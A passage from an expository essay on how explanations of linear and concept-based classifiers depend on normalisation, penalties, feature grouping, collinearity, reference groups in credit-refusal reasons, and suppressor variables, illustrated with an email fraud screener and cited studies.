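Standardising before training is the usual remedy, but there are several ways to do it, and Larsson (2025) warns in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that the choice can dramatically change the resulting model. Larsson focuses on yes-or-no features and shows that the share of yeses directly affects the coefficients. This is plausible given the ridge formula. With λ at 0.01, a feature present in half the cases has a variance of 0.25 and keeps 96% of its weight, while one present in 1% of cases has a variance of about 0.01 and keeps about half. Dividing by the standard deviation counteracts this in ridge regression, and dividing by the variance does so in the lasso, but both make the estimates noisier.

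A small contribution from a rare concept may therefore result from the penalty. The list is still accurate about the model, which does give the concept little weight, but this does not mean that the concept has little to do with fraud.

A ridge penalty also selects one set of weights from the many that give a softmax model the same probabilities. It selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, in which each concept's weights average zero across the options. The contributions to one option then compare it with the average of all the options. This comparison is definite, but few readers of a list of contributions would guess it.

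### Grouping ages into ranges

Changes of unit and zero point are linear, and they don't alter centred contributions. Analysts also recode variables in nonlinear ways, and one of the most common is replacing exact ages with ranges. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how this affects explanations. They trained a model made of many decision trees on census data for 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained its predictions with SHAP, which, like centring, measures each feature against typical inputs.

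For one person, age ranked first with a score of 0.99. The researchers then divided the ages into 12 ranges of equal width and gave the explanation method the median age of each range instead of the exact age. Age fell to fifth place with a score of 0.37, although the model had not changed. The researchers illustrate the intuition behind such drops with an invented loan applicant aged 30. An age of exactly 30 is unusually low among the applicants, while "under 50" is quite typical, and a typical value gets little credit or blame.

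The shifts were larger when they also retrained the model on the grouped ages. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, though the ranking is long because each category of occupation, race and so on has its own entry. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Its importance rose again when the age ranges were narrower and more numerous. These larger shifts may reflect a change in the model as well as in the explanation, because a model that sees only coarse ages may rely on age less. The drop from first to fifth place without retraining is clearer evidence about the explanation, but it concerns only one person.

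Hwang and colleagues then tested whether a vendor could use this to deceive an auditor. They kept the model fixed and had an optimisation program choose the boundaries of the age ranges to push age as far down the list as possible. They also checked how often the scores in the explanation still added up to the model's actual prediction (earns more or earns less). They did for at least 88% of people, even where age had dropped sharply. A simpler change hid the importance of race in a second dataset, on public health insurance. Merging White and Black people into one category brought it close to zero, and the predictions still matched in about 98% of cases.

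That safeguard is weak, as the email screener example shows. Suppose a vendor's explanation tool replaces the activation of 0.9 for "time pressure" with 0.82, the median of its range. The centred contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the total from 1.1 to 0.94. The total is still above 0, so the explanation passes a test of the decision alone. Comparing the total with the actual score would reveal the missing 0.16. An auditor of a linear model can always make that comparison if the vendor provides the activations the model actually used.

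Categories can also produce duplicate entries, because software often turns a yes-or-no fact into two columns. Hwang and colleagues describe a medical model that in effect lists "smoker = no" and "not smoker = yes" as separate reasons for a low risk of lung cancer. They add such entries together, which is enough for SHAP scores but not for raw contributions. One of the two columns is always 1 and the other 0, so adding 5 to both weights and subtracting 5 from the bias raises the combined entry by 5 without changing any prediction. Centring removes this arbitrary shift too.

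### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to choose reference values for decades. When a lender refuses an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the principal reasons. Lenders usually pick these from a list of standard phrases, or reason codes, such as "length of employment". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

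The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. The part on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, covers credit scores made up of points for separate factors. It lets a lender choose the factors on which the applicant "fell furthest below the average score" of applicants who were "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The lender may instead use the average of all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

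In a scorecard that adds up points, the points for a factor are its contribution. Both methods therefore rank centred contributions, and they differ only in the reference value. Suppose the pass mark is 120 and an applicant scores 85:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 12 |
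| Use of available credit | 30 | 42 | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 15 |

This applicant's main problem is payment history when compared with people who just passed, but use of available credit when compared with all applicants. A lender who looked for the factor with the fewest points would name length of credit history, which is not the main problem in either comparison. The lender's answer would change if someone moved that factor's zero point.

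In a scorecard like this, changing the comparison group shifts every refused applicant's shortfalls by the same amounts. Moving from all applicants to those who just passed adds 8 points to the shortfall on payment history and takes 6 and 10 points off the other two. The effect on the notice also depends on how many reasons the lender gives. The CFPB sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If this lender gives three, both methods produce the same reasons in a different order. If it gives two, the choice of method determines whether length of credit history or payment history appears.

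The two methods date from a 1985 staff interpretation and are still in force. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about decisions made with complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In April 2026 the bureau published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect in July. They rewrite the commentary on subjects such as discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but not the comment on choosing reasons. Two organisations sued over the amendments on October 29. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the suit concerns three protections that the bureau had removed or narrowed, not the method for choosing reasons.

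Lenders now also use models that aren't simple sums, and the reference group matters there too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payments contributed most to the gap in scores. When the comparison group was instead narrowly passing applicants with more similar payment records, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the same model's largest contribution came from revolving credit use. Both groups had passed, so a rule requiring only a comparison with successful applicants would not determine the main reason.

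*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares applicants with a single reference point instead of a group. In its worked example, the lender accepts anyone whose estimated probability of default is 25% or less. The reference point is set at the 75th percentile of each variable and has a default probability of 1.6%, far safer than the lender requires. For one refused applicant, the age of the credit record accounts for about 59% of the difference from this reference point, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounts for about 31%. These percentages show how the applicant differs from an excellent prospect, and they may differ from the percentages for a comparison with people who barely qualified, which is usually closer to what an applicant hopes to learn.

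*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons. The procedure uses a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with reference records. For a plain weighted sum, this version gives the same result as a centred contribution. The paper finds that the purpose and rules of the notice justify some of the bank's choices, but that the mathematical properties of the method cannot justify the rest. An applicant has little chance of noticing such choices, because under the commentary a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and need not name the comparison group in the notice.

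## Correlated concepts and weights the data do not settle

The email screener has had only one concept for urgency so far. Suppose its builders add a near-duplicate, "urgent wording", which responds to phrases such as "act now", while "time pressure" responds to deadlines. In this company's mail the two nearly always go together, and both have an activation of 0.9 in the flagged message. Training might then arrive at any of these weights:

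| Weights (time pressure, urgent wording) | Contribution of time pressure | Contribution of urgent wording | Sum of the two | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Time pressure |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Payment request |
| 5, −3 | 4.5 | −2.7 | 1.8 | Time pressure |

The bias and the other two contributions are the same as before, so the score is 1.1 in every row and the screener flags the message. But the explanations are quite different. With weights of 1 and 1, "payment request" ranks first at 1.5, although urgency as a whole still adds 1.8. With 5 and −3, "urgent wording" becomes the strongest reason for letting the message through.

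Centring doesn't settle the weights. If "urgent wording" also averages 0.8, the centred contributions of the pair could be 0.2 and 0, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.5 and −0.3, depending on the weights. These contributions differ even though none of them depends on a unit or a zero point.

The three models give the same score only when the two concepts have equal activations. A pushy newsletter with no real deadline might have activations of 0.2 for "time pressure" and 0.9 for "urgent wording" but otherwise match the flagged message. It would score −0.3 with the weights 2 and 0, 0.4 with 1 and 1, and −2.4 with 5 and −3, so only the model with equal weights would flag it. If the training mail contains hardly any messages like this, accuracy on that mail can't show which weights are right.

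### How uncertain the weights become

In ordinary linear regression there is an exact formula for the problem. The variance of an estimated weight measures how much the weight would vary if we repeated the training on fresh samples of the same size:

Var(ŵⱼ) = σ² / (n × SDⱼ²) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, n is the number of training cases, and SDⱼ is the standard deviation of concept j. Rⱼ² is the share of that concept's variation that the other concepts explain. The last factor, known as the variance inflation factor, is 1 when Rⱼ² is 0 and grows without limit as Rⱼ² approaches 1. A similar formula holds for models of yes-or-no outcomes, but it gives more weight to cases with an uncertain outcome.

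The last factor arises because training can learn the separate weight of "time pressure" only from variation that the other concepts don't share. That variation comes from emails that have a deadline without urgent wording, or urgent wording without a deadline. There are few of these, so noise in their outcomes has a large effect on the estimate.

Suppose the two urgency concepts have a correlation of 0.95 and neither is correlated with the other concepts. Then Rⱼ² is 0.95², or 0.9025, and the last factor is about 10.3. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.2 times what it would be without the duplicate. If the weight of 2.0 would otherwise have a standard error of 0.3, its plausible range (two standard errors either way) widens from 1.4–2.6 to about 0.1–3.9. The builders would need roughly ten times as many emails to restore the original precision. At a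 correlation of 0.99, the standard error is about seven times what it would be without the duplicate.

Errors of this size can reverse a weight's sign. Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019) warn in *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares* that high collinearity can change the signs of coefficients and inflate their values until they are practically meaningless as measures of importance. The pair 5 and −3 has both a changed sign and inflated values.

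The data determine the total weight on urgency, the sum of the two weights, much more precisely than its split between the two concepts. If both concepts have the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of the sum about 28% smaller than it would be for uncorrelated concepts, and the standard error of the difference about 4.5 times larger.

An explanation can therefore show one bar for the group, "urgency: 1.8". In all three versions of the screener, that bar has the same value and is back at the top of the list. But somebody has to decide which concepts form a group, and the choice isn't always obvious. "Time pressure" and "payment request" might have a correlation of 0.8, yet few readers would want a single bar for both. The group sum is also stable only for emails in which the concepts occur together as usual. For the newsletter, it is 0.4, 1.1 or −1.7, depending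 on the weights.

### Activations that sum to one

In some models the redundancy is exact. A concept layer may describe one part of the input with a set of alternatives whose activations always add up to one, as probabilities do. We can then add any constant to all the weights in the set and subtract it from the bias without changing the scores, as with the two smoker columns in the previous section.

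Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, met this problem in a model that grades pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. The model uses eight concepts from a clinical scale, covering three states of the ears, two of the eyes and three of the nose. For each part of the face it detects, it assigns the possible states values that sum to one, and a linear layer converts these values into scores for three levels of pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the raw signs of the weights are meaningless, and they subtract the average weight within each part of the face before reporting them.

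For example, ear weights of 11, 13 and 15 and ear weights of −4, −2 and 0 could belong to the same model with different biases. After the subtraction, both sets become −2, 0 and 2. A reader can conclude that changing from the first ear state to the third adds 4 to the score, but whether the first state counts "against" pain depends on what we compare it with. Centring the activations, as in the previous section, fixes the combined contribution of the ears, but the three separate entries still depend on the constant.

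The redundancy in the sheep model is exact only if every photograph shows each part of the face once. When the model detects two ears, it takes the higher score for each state, so the three ear activations can add up to more than one. The data then contain a little information about the constant, though probably not enough to estimate it reliably.

### How penalties choose among equivalent weights

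Most training procedures don't leave the choice to chance. Penalties on large weights, which the previous section introduced, favour some of the equivalent solutions over others:

| Weights | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, −3 | 34 | 8 |

Both penalties rule out the large weights 5 and −3, and ridge also prefers an even split. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) states that if a model contains k identical variables, ridge gives each one 1/k of the weight it would get alone. A concept can therefore rank lower just because the builders included it several times. If the screener had five near-identical urgency concepts, each would contribute about 0.36 to the flagged email, smaller in magnitude than the contribution of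 "payment request" or "known sender". A vendor could hide the role of urgency by adding synonyms.

When two concepts are exact duplicates, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 are equally good solutions to the lasso problem. Friedman and colleagues write that the problem "breaks down" in this case, and in practice the software's procedure determines the weights. For near-duplicates, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and chance variation in the sample can determine which one it keeps. Adding even a small ridge penalty, as the elastic net does, removes the tie.

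Dropping real predictors can have little visible effect on a model's accuracy. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports a simulation with seven predictors, all of which affected the outcome and four of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other. According to the review, the lasso and several of its relatives can select a random subset of those four. With only three events (cases in which the outcome occurred) per predictor, the median probability that the model ranked a case with the event above one without it was 0.868 for the lasso and 0.872 for ridge. A user would hardly notice this difference, although ridge keeps all four correlated predictors and the lasso may keep only some of them.

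When concepts are correlated, a weight of zero is weak evidence that the model does not use a forbidden factor. Suppose the screener has concepts for foreign bank details and foreign phone numbers, which nearly always occur together. If the lasso drops bank details, the list will show no role for them, but all their weight may have moved to phone numbers.

### Holding the other concepts fixed or letting them move

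A weight gives the change in score when one activation changes and the others stay fixed. People often read it as the typical difference in score between emails with more and less of that concept, but the two quantities differ when concepts are correlated.

Let b be the amount by which "urgent wording" typically rises when "time pressure" rises by one unit. If nothing else moves with them, the effect of "time pressure" when its companion moves along is

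w(time pressure) + b × w(urgent wording)

With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.95, b is 0.95 in both directions. A rise of 0.1 in one concept then changes the score as follows:

| Weights | Time pressure, other fixed | Time pressure, other moves along | Urgent wording, other fixed | Urgent wording, other moves along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
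| 5, −3 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.18 |

The held-fixed effects differ even in sign across the three models, but the moving-together effects are nearly the same. With the weights 5 and −3, raising only the activation of "urgent wording" lowers the score, even though emails with more urgent wording tend to score higher.

The held-fixed reading is the right one for predicting the effect of an intervention inside the model, but it can also describe emails that hardly exist, such as one with a desperate deadline and perfectly calm wording. The moving-together reading describes the mail the company receives, so it would change at another company. A sender cannot use either reading to predict exactly what a rewrite would do. Deleting "act now" might lower both activations, but not necessarily in the same proportion as they vary across other people's emails.

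Statisticians use the standardised coefficient for the held-fixed reading and the structure coefficient for the other. The structure coefficient is a variable's correlation with the model's predicted score, which is the validity defined in an earlier section with the score as the outcome. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* repeats the advice to look at both coefficients when predictors are correlated. A low weight with a high structure coefficient is a sign of collinearity, and a high weight with a low structure coefficient is a sign of a suppressor, a variable that helps by cancelling noise in another.

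A concept with zero weight can still be correlated with higher scores, as nationality was in an earlier example. In the first row of the table, "urgent wording" has zero weight, but its effect is still 0.19 when the concept correlated with it changes too.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Collinearity is one reason that many good models can have similar error rates on the same data. According to the survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" to modelling in 2001 to describe this multiplicity of good models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as models trained on the same data with similarly high performance. Two concept bottleneck models in such a set can differ in their final weights and in how they estimate the concepts.

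Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much this affects explanations. They trained ten models from different random seeds on each of several image collections and kept those whose accuracy on both the final answer and the concepts was within about 1.5% of a reference model's. They then used SHAP to find each model's ten most important concepts over the whole dataset. If all the models agreed, their combined lists would contain ten different concepts, but they contained 43 for a collection of animal photographs and 51 for a collection of birds.

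The animal collection has 85 concepts, and ten random lists of ten would name about 61 different ones, so 43 is closer to chance than to full agreement. The count may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two concepts of almost equal importance can swap places around tenth position.

One of the comparison methods in the same paper is closer to the email example. Its ten models share a single concept predictor, so they have identical activations for every image and differ only in the final classifier. Training encouraged them to make different predictions. Explanations of the accurate models included 33 different concepts in total for the animals and 19 for CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday objects and animals. Full retraining produced 36 on CIFAR-10. Differences in the final weights alone can therefore produce much of the variety, but not all.

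Feng and colleagues' own method, which trains models to estimate the concepts differently while staying accurate, raised the totals to 59 for the animals and 63 for the birds. The researchers listed the five largest contributions to the class "beaver" in five of these models. One model relies almost entirely on absent traits, such as "fly", "stripes" and "desert". Another gives positive weight to "chewteeth" and "small", which are present. In a third, the absence of "hands" outweighs everything else. The models had judged every listed concept correctly, so a reader couldn't dismiss any of the lists as the result of misreading the animal. The example shows how far explanations can diverge when researchers train models to differ, and ordinary retraining would usually produce less contrast.

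*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) found much closer agreement. Two bird classifiers with 22 hand-labelled concepts and different random seeds shared an average of 4.45 of their five largest weights for each species. Two random lists of five would share about 1.1. But these classifiers learn their final weights from the human labels, which are the same for every seed, so changing the seed should have little effect on the weights. Retraining on a new sample of labelled photographs would be a harder test.

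Espinosa Zarlenga also trained models with 500 extra, unnamed activations. Without further precautions, such a model shared only 2.01 of its five largest weights per species with the 22-concept model. Training that also rewarded correct answers after someone had filled in the true concept values raised the overlap to 4.31. This is good evidence that builders have some control over instability.

A medical model gives a similar result. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes a system that explains predictions of patient deaths using concepts learned from data. The researchers fixed the concepts and retrained only the part that selects among them, using five seeds. The resulting importance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings).

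Slightly different training data is enough to change the weights of linear probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes on two language models. Each probe predicts whether an internal state from the model's step-by-step reasoning leads to a correct answer when copied into a run without such reasoning. The researchers fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, so any two versions shared about three quarters of their training data. They compared the weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 on one language model and 0.84 on the other, an angle of about 35 degrees. The probes' performance barely varied between versions.

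The same study computed the difference between the average activations of successful and failed states. This difference had the same direction almost every time, with a median similarity of 0.99 for the least similar pair. Like the moving-together reading, it does not adjust for what the other activations already explain. As in the email table, it stays stable while the held-fixed weights change.

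Different ways of fitting a probe can also give different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), three methods for detecting which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow produced three distinct directions. But the methods' best accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, and came from different layers, so this is weaker evidence that equally good probes can differ in direction.

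The builders' choice of concepts is another source of arbitrariness. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) constructed a small dataset of six clusters of points and 15 possible concepts, each a line that separates some clusters from others. A model needs at least three concepts to classify the points, and seven combinations do so accurately. Several methods of choosing 20 proposals from a large pool of accurate models found only one of the seven combinations, while the best method found six. Someone who trains one model in the usual way gets one combination and does not learn that others exist.

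A model can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares models that add a concept layer to an already trained network with models that replace the concepts with random combinations of the network's activations. When both used the same number of inputs, the models with learned concepts were only marginally more accurate. A good test score therefore can't confirm that the named concepts are the ones that matter for the task.

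### Does it matter if only one model is in use?

The screener's vendor might reply that the deployed model has only one set of weights. If these are 5 and −3, "time pressure" contributes 4.5 to the flagged email's score, and setting it to zero would lower the score by 4.5. The other models that the vendor could have trained did not score the email.

This is correct, and it is enough for a customer who asks how this screener treated this email. The weights also determine how the screener treats messages in which the correlated concepts do not appear together. An overseer can construct such messages, like the newsletter, and check how the deployed screener handles them.

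The reply fails when people use the contributions to learn about fraud. A reader who sees a contribution of −2.7 may conclude that scammers avoid urgent wording. But another training run on the same mail might have given the concept a weight of 1, with the same accuracy and the same decision on this email. An explanation can match the deployed model exactly and still describe only one of many models that fit the same mail equally well. Fixing the list of concepts doesn't settle the weights either, since all three versions of the screener use the same concepts with different weights.

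Relying on the top-ranked concept also fails when the vendor retrains the model. An auditor may approve the screener in January partly because "time pressure" ranks first in most lists. In February, a retrained version makes nearly the same decisions, but "payment request" now ranks first. This can happen without any change in the company's mail or the screener's accuracy. Other properties can change with the weights too. Feng and colleagues trained ten models with comparable accuracy on a collection of celebrity photographs and measured how much better each was at recognising a trait in one group of people than in another. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a fairness check on one version is weak evidence about the next.

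An overseer can find out how much of a list depends on the training run by having the vendor refit the final layer many times on new samples of the training mail, with the concept activations held fixed. This takes little compute because that layer is linear. If "payment request" contributes about 1.5 every time while the two urgency concepts switch order, the data determine the first number fairly well but not the split between the other two. The same refits give a range for each concept's rank. They don't cover differences caused by retraining the concept predictor. Measuring those requires the experiment that Feng and colleagues ran, which takes more compute.

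A vendor with many equally accurate models can also choose the one whose explanations look best. Feng and colleagues see this choice as an advantage for users, who could avoid a model that relies on a dubious concept, but they warn that vendors could cherry-pick after the fact. They suggest that vendors fix the selection criteria in advance, apply them to held-out data, and report the whole set of models alongside the selected one.

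## Large weights on variables unrelated to the target

A variable can have a large, precisely estimated weight in a model even though it has no relation to the target, the outcome the model learns to predict. Refitting the model on new samples reveals imprecisely estimated weights but not this problem. Psychologists call such a variable a suppressor and have discussed the idea since 1941.

Suppose that the screener's "payment request" concept responds to fraud but also to ordinary invoices, which pile up at the end of the month. The builders add a concept called "month end", which measures only how heavy the invoicing is. Fraud is equally common on every day. If we measure both concepts from their averages, we can write

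x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where x₁ is "payment request", x₂ is "month end", s is the part that comes from fraud and d is the seasonal part, which is independent of s. Weights of 1 and −1 give x₁ − x₂ = s, a perfect fraud score. No other weights recover s exactly, so training on enough mail will arrive at these every time. "Month end" gets a weight as large as that of "payment request", although knowing the date tells us nothing about whether a message is fraudulent.

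Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same two equations in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against the common practice of reading a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a process occurs. In their example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place. According to the paper, the two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the sensors picks up the signal.

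A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than the informative variable's weight. In a second example from the paper, two classes differ by three units in x₁ and not at all in x₂, and the noise in the two variables is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

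Part of that doubling comes from units, because x₂ varies much less than x₁. Multiplying each weight by its variable's standard deviation gives a dispersion importance of about 1.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so the informative variable ranks first. But the suppressor can still rank first after standardising. Suppose the screener also has a concept "invoice attached", and that both it and "payment request" equal s + d plus independent noise. The weight on "month end" now has to cancel the seasonal part of both concepts, so the best weights are in the ratio 1, 1 and −2. If s, d and each noise term have a variance of 1, the dispersion importances are in the ratio 1.7, 1.7 and 2.0, with the suppressor highest.

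### From weights to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues' remedy reverses the direction of the model. A classifier computes a score from the activations. A forward model describes how each activation goes with the score. If ŝ is the score and we measure everything from its average,

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

where εⱼ is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with the score. To find aⱼ, we multiply both sides by ŝ and average over all inputs. The noise term drops out, which leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼ × Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is itself the weighted sum Σ wₖxₖ, we can expand the covariance and get

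aⱼ = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) wₖ / Var(ŝ)

The formula multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the resulting list of a's is called the pattern. In the email example, let s and d each have a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, their covariance is 1, and the score has a variance of 1:

a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1). In the second example, the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

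A pattern entry is closely related to the structure coefficient from the previous section, but it uses a covariance instead of a correlation, so its size depends on the concept's unit. Recording a concept as a percentage instead of a fraction makes its pattern entry a hundred times larger and its raw weight a hundred times smaller. An entry of zero stays zero in any unit, so the pattern is better for identifying suppressors than for ranking the other concepts.

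### Where the remedy stops working

The formula is valid for any linear score, however the builders fitted it. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so we can interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say that the signals in brain recordings are almost always correlated, and the concepts in an email screener probably are too.

A suppressor's entry in the pattern is exactly zero only if the model cancels the unwanted part completely, which a penalty on large weights can prevent. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the email score is s + 0.5d and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4). "Month end" has a positive entry even though its weight is negative and it is unrelated to fraud. The entry is correct about the score, which still rises at the end of the month, and would mislead only a reader who took it as a fact about fraud.

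A variable with zero weight in the model can also have a large entry in the pattern, because it can still be correlated with the model's score. In the extreme case of ordinary least-squares regression, each input's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the actual outcome in the training data, so we could calculate the pattern, up to a common factor, without fitting a model. With other fitting methods, the two covariances can differ. *Network-level enrichment*, a study that predicts people's ages from brain connectivity, therefore states that its patterns use predicted age, not actual age.

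The pattern also describes a whole collection of inputs. It is the same for every email, so a customer can't use it to learn what drove one decision.

### Tests on data with known suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested common attribution methods on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images for which the right answer was known. In each image, a class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner is the counterpart of "month end" because it has no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to reduce the distractor's effect in the upper left. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained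 linear classifiers on them.

They then measured how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest, using the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost always right, the pattern came close to 1. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. SHAP was in between. Permutation importance even gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which contains only the signal.

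The pattern's success is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key counts a pixel as important if it is statistically related to the class, and in these images the pattern estimates that relation directly. The results for the other methods are more informative. They show that a suppressor can make up much of an ordinary explanation even when the classifier is nearly perfect. The researchers also tried two methods related to the pattern that produce a map for each image. For the image they show, these maps closely matched the maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image.

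Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact formulas for a problem with one informative variable and one suppressor. The results divide the methods as follows:

| Gives the suppressor zero | Gives the suppressor a non-zero score |
|---|---|
| The pattern | The model's weights |
| FIRM, which measures how far the average score varies with one feature | LIME and SHAP |
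| Marginal plots, which show the average score at each value of a feature | Permutation importance |
| | Partial dependence plots, which vary one feature and average over the others as if they were unrelated |
| | Counterfactuals, which look for the smallest change that reverses a decision |

Unlike most methods in the right column, those in the left column account for how the features vary together. The conditional version of SHAP, in the right column, also does this but still gives the suppressor a score. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and the noise variances from the paper's illustrations, the formula for permutation importance gives about 1.9 for the informative variable and 0.5 for the suppressor. In another of the paper's cases, the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative variable's, so keeping only the top-ranked variables doesn't reliably exclude suppressors.

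A popular check on explanations is to delete the features they rank highly and see whether the model gets worse. This doesn't help either. Deleting a suppressor makes the model worse because the noise returns, so the check confirms that the suppressor was important.

It is much less clear how often this matters in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, used recordings from electrodes inside a patient's brain. They randomly labelled stretches of rest as condition A or B and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels during A, so the noise was real but they knew which channels had the signal. The two kinds of linear classifier they tested ranked signal-free channels too highly only when the signal was weak, and those channels rarely reached the top ten. This is decent evidence that large suppressor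 weights are not inevitable. But it comes from one patient, and the researchers didn't vary how strongly the noise was correlated across channels, which is what creates suppressors. They also concede that it is hard to tell whether a given real problem is a safe case. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that the sizes in their benchmark hold elsewhere, and they recommend simulations that imitate each application.

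### An extension to non-linear models

The pattern requires a single set of weights, which a non-linear model doesn't have. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, which works on one input at a time. It first approximates the model near that input with a linear formula, as LIME does. It then calculates the covariance between each feature and the formula's output across training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the input. Dividing each covariance by the variance of that output, plus a small constant for stability, gives a local pattern.

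The smallest test of PatternLocal has three variables, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. LIME gives x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gives it almost none. The paper's proof that PatternLocal's importance for x₃ is exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which is reasonable if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow, round neighbourhood, the features look nearly uncorrelated and equally variable, and the local pattern turns back into the local weights. PatternLocal therefore depends on a well-chosen neighbourhood.

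The larger tests had mixed results. In one benchmark, neural networks classify 64 × 64 images by the block shapes hidden in them, and smoothed background noise turns some pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved around in smoothed noise, two simple edge detectors, which don't use the model, did as well or better.

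The second benchmark uses brain scans with artificial lesions. The main measure is how far the importance would have to move to land on the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance, so lower is better:

| Method | All regions | Only regions scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

Integrated gradients, an older method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image, easily beats PatternLocal when every region counts, but loses to it when only the top-scoring regions do. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that the second comparison is closer to how people use such maps. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods"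 on both benchmarks is too strong.

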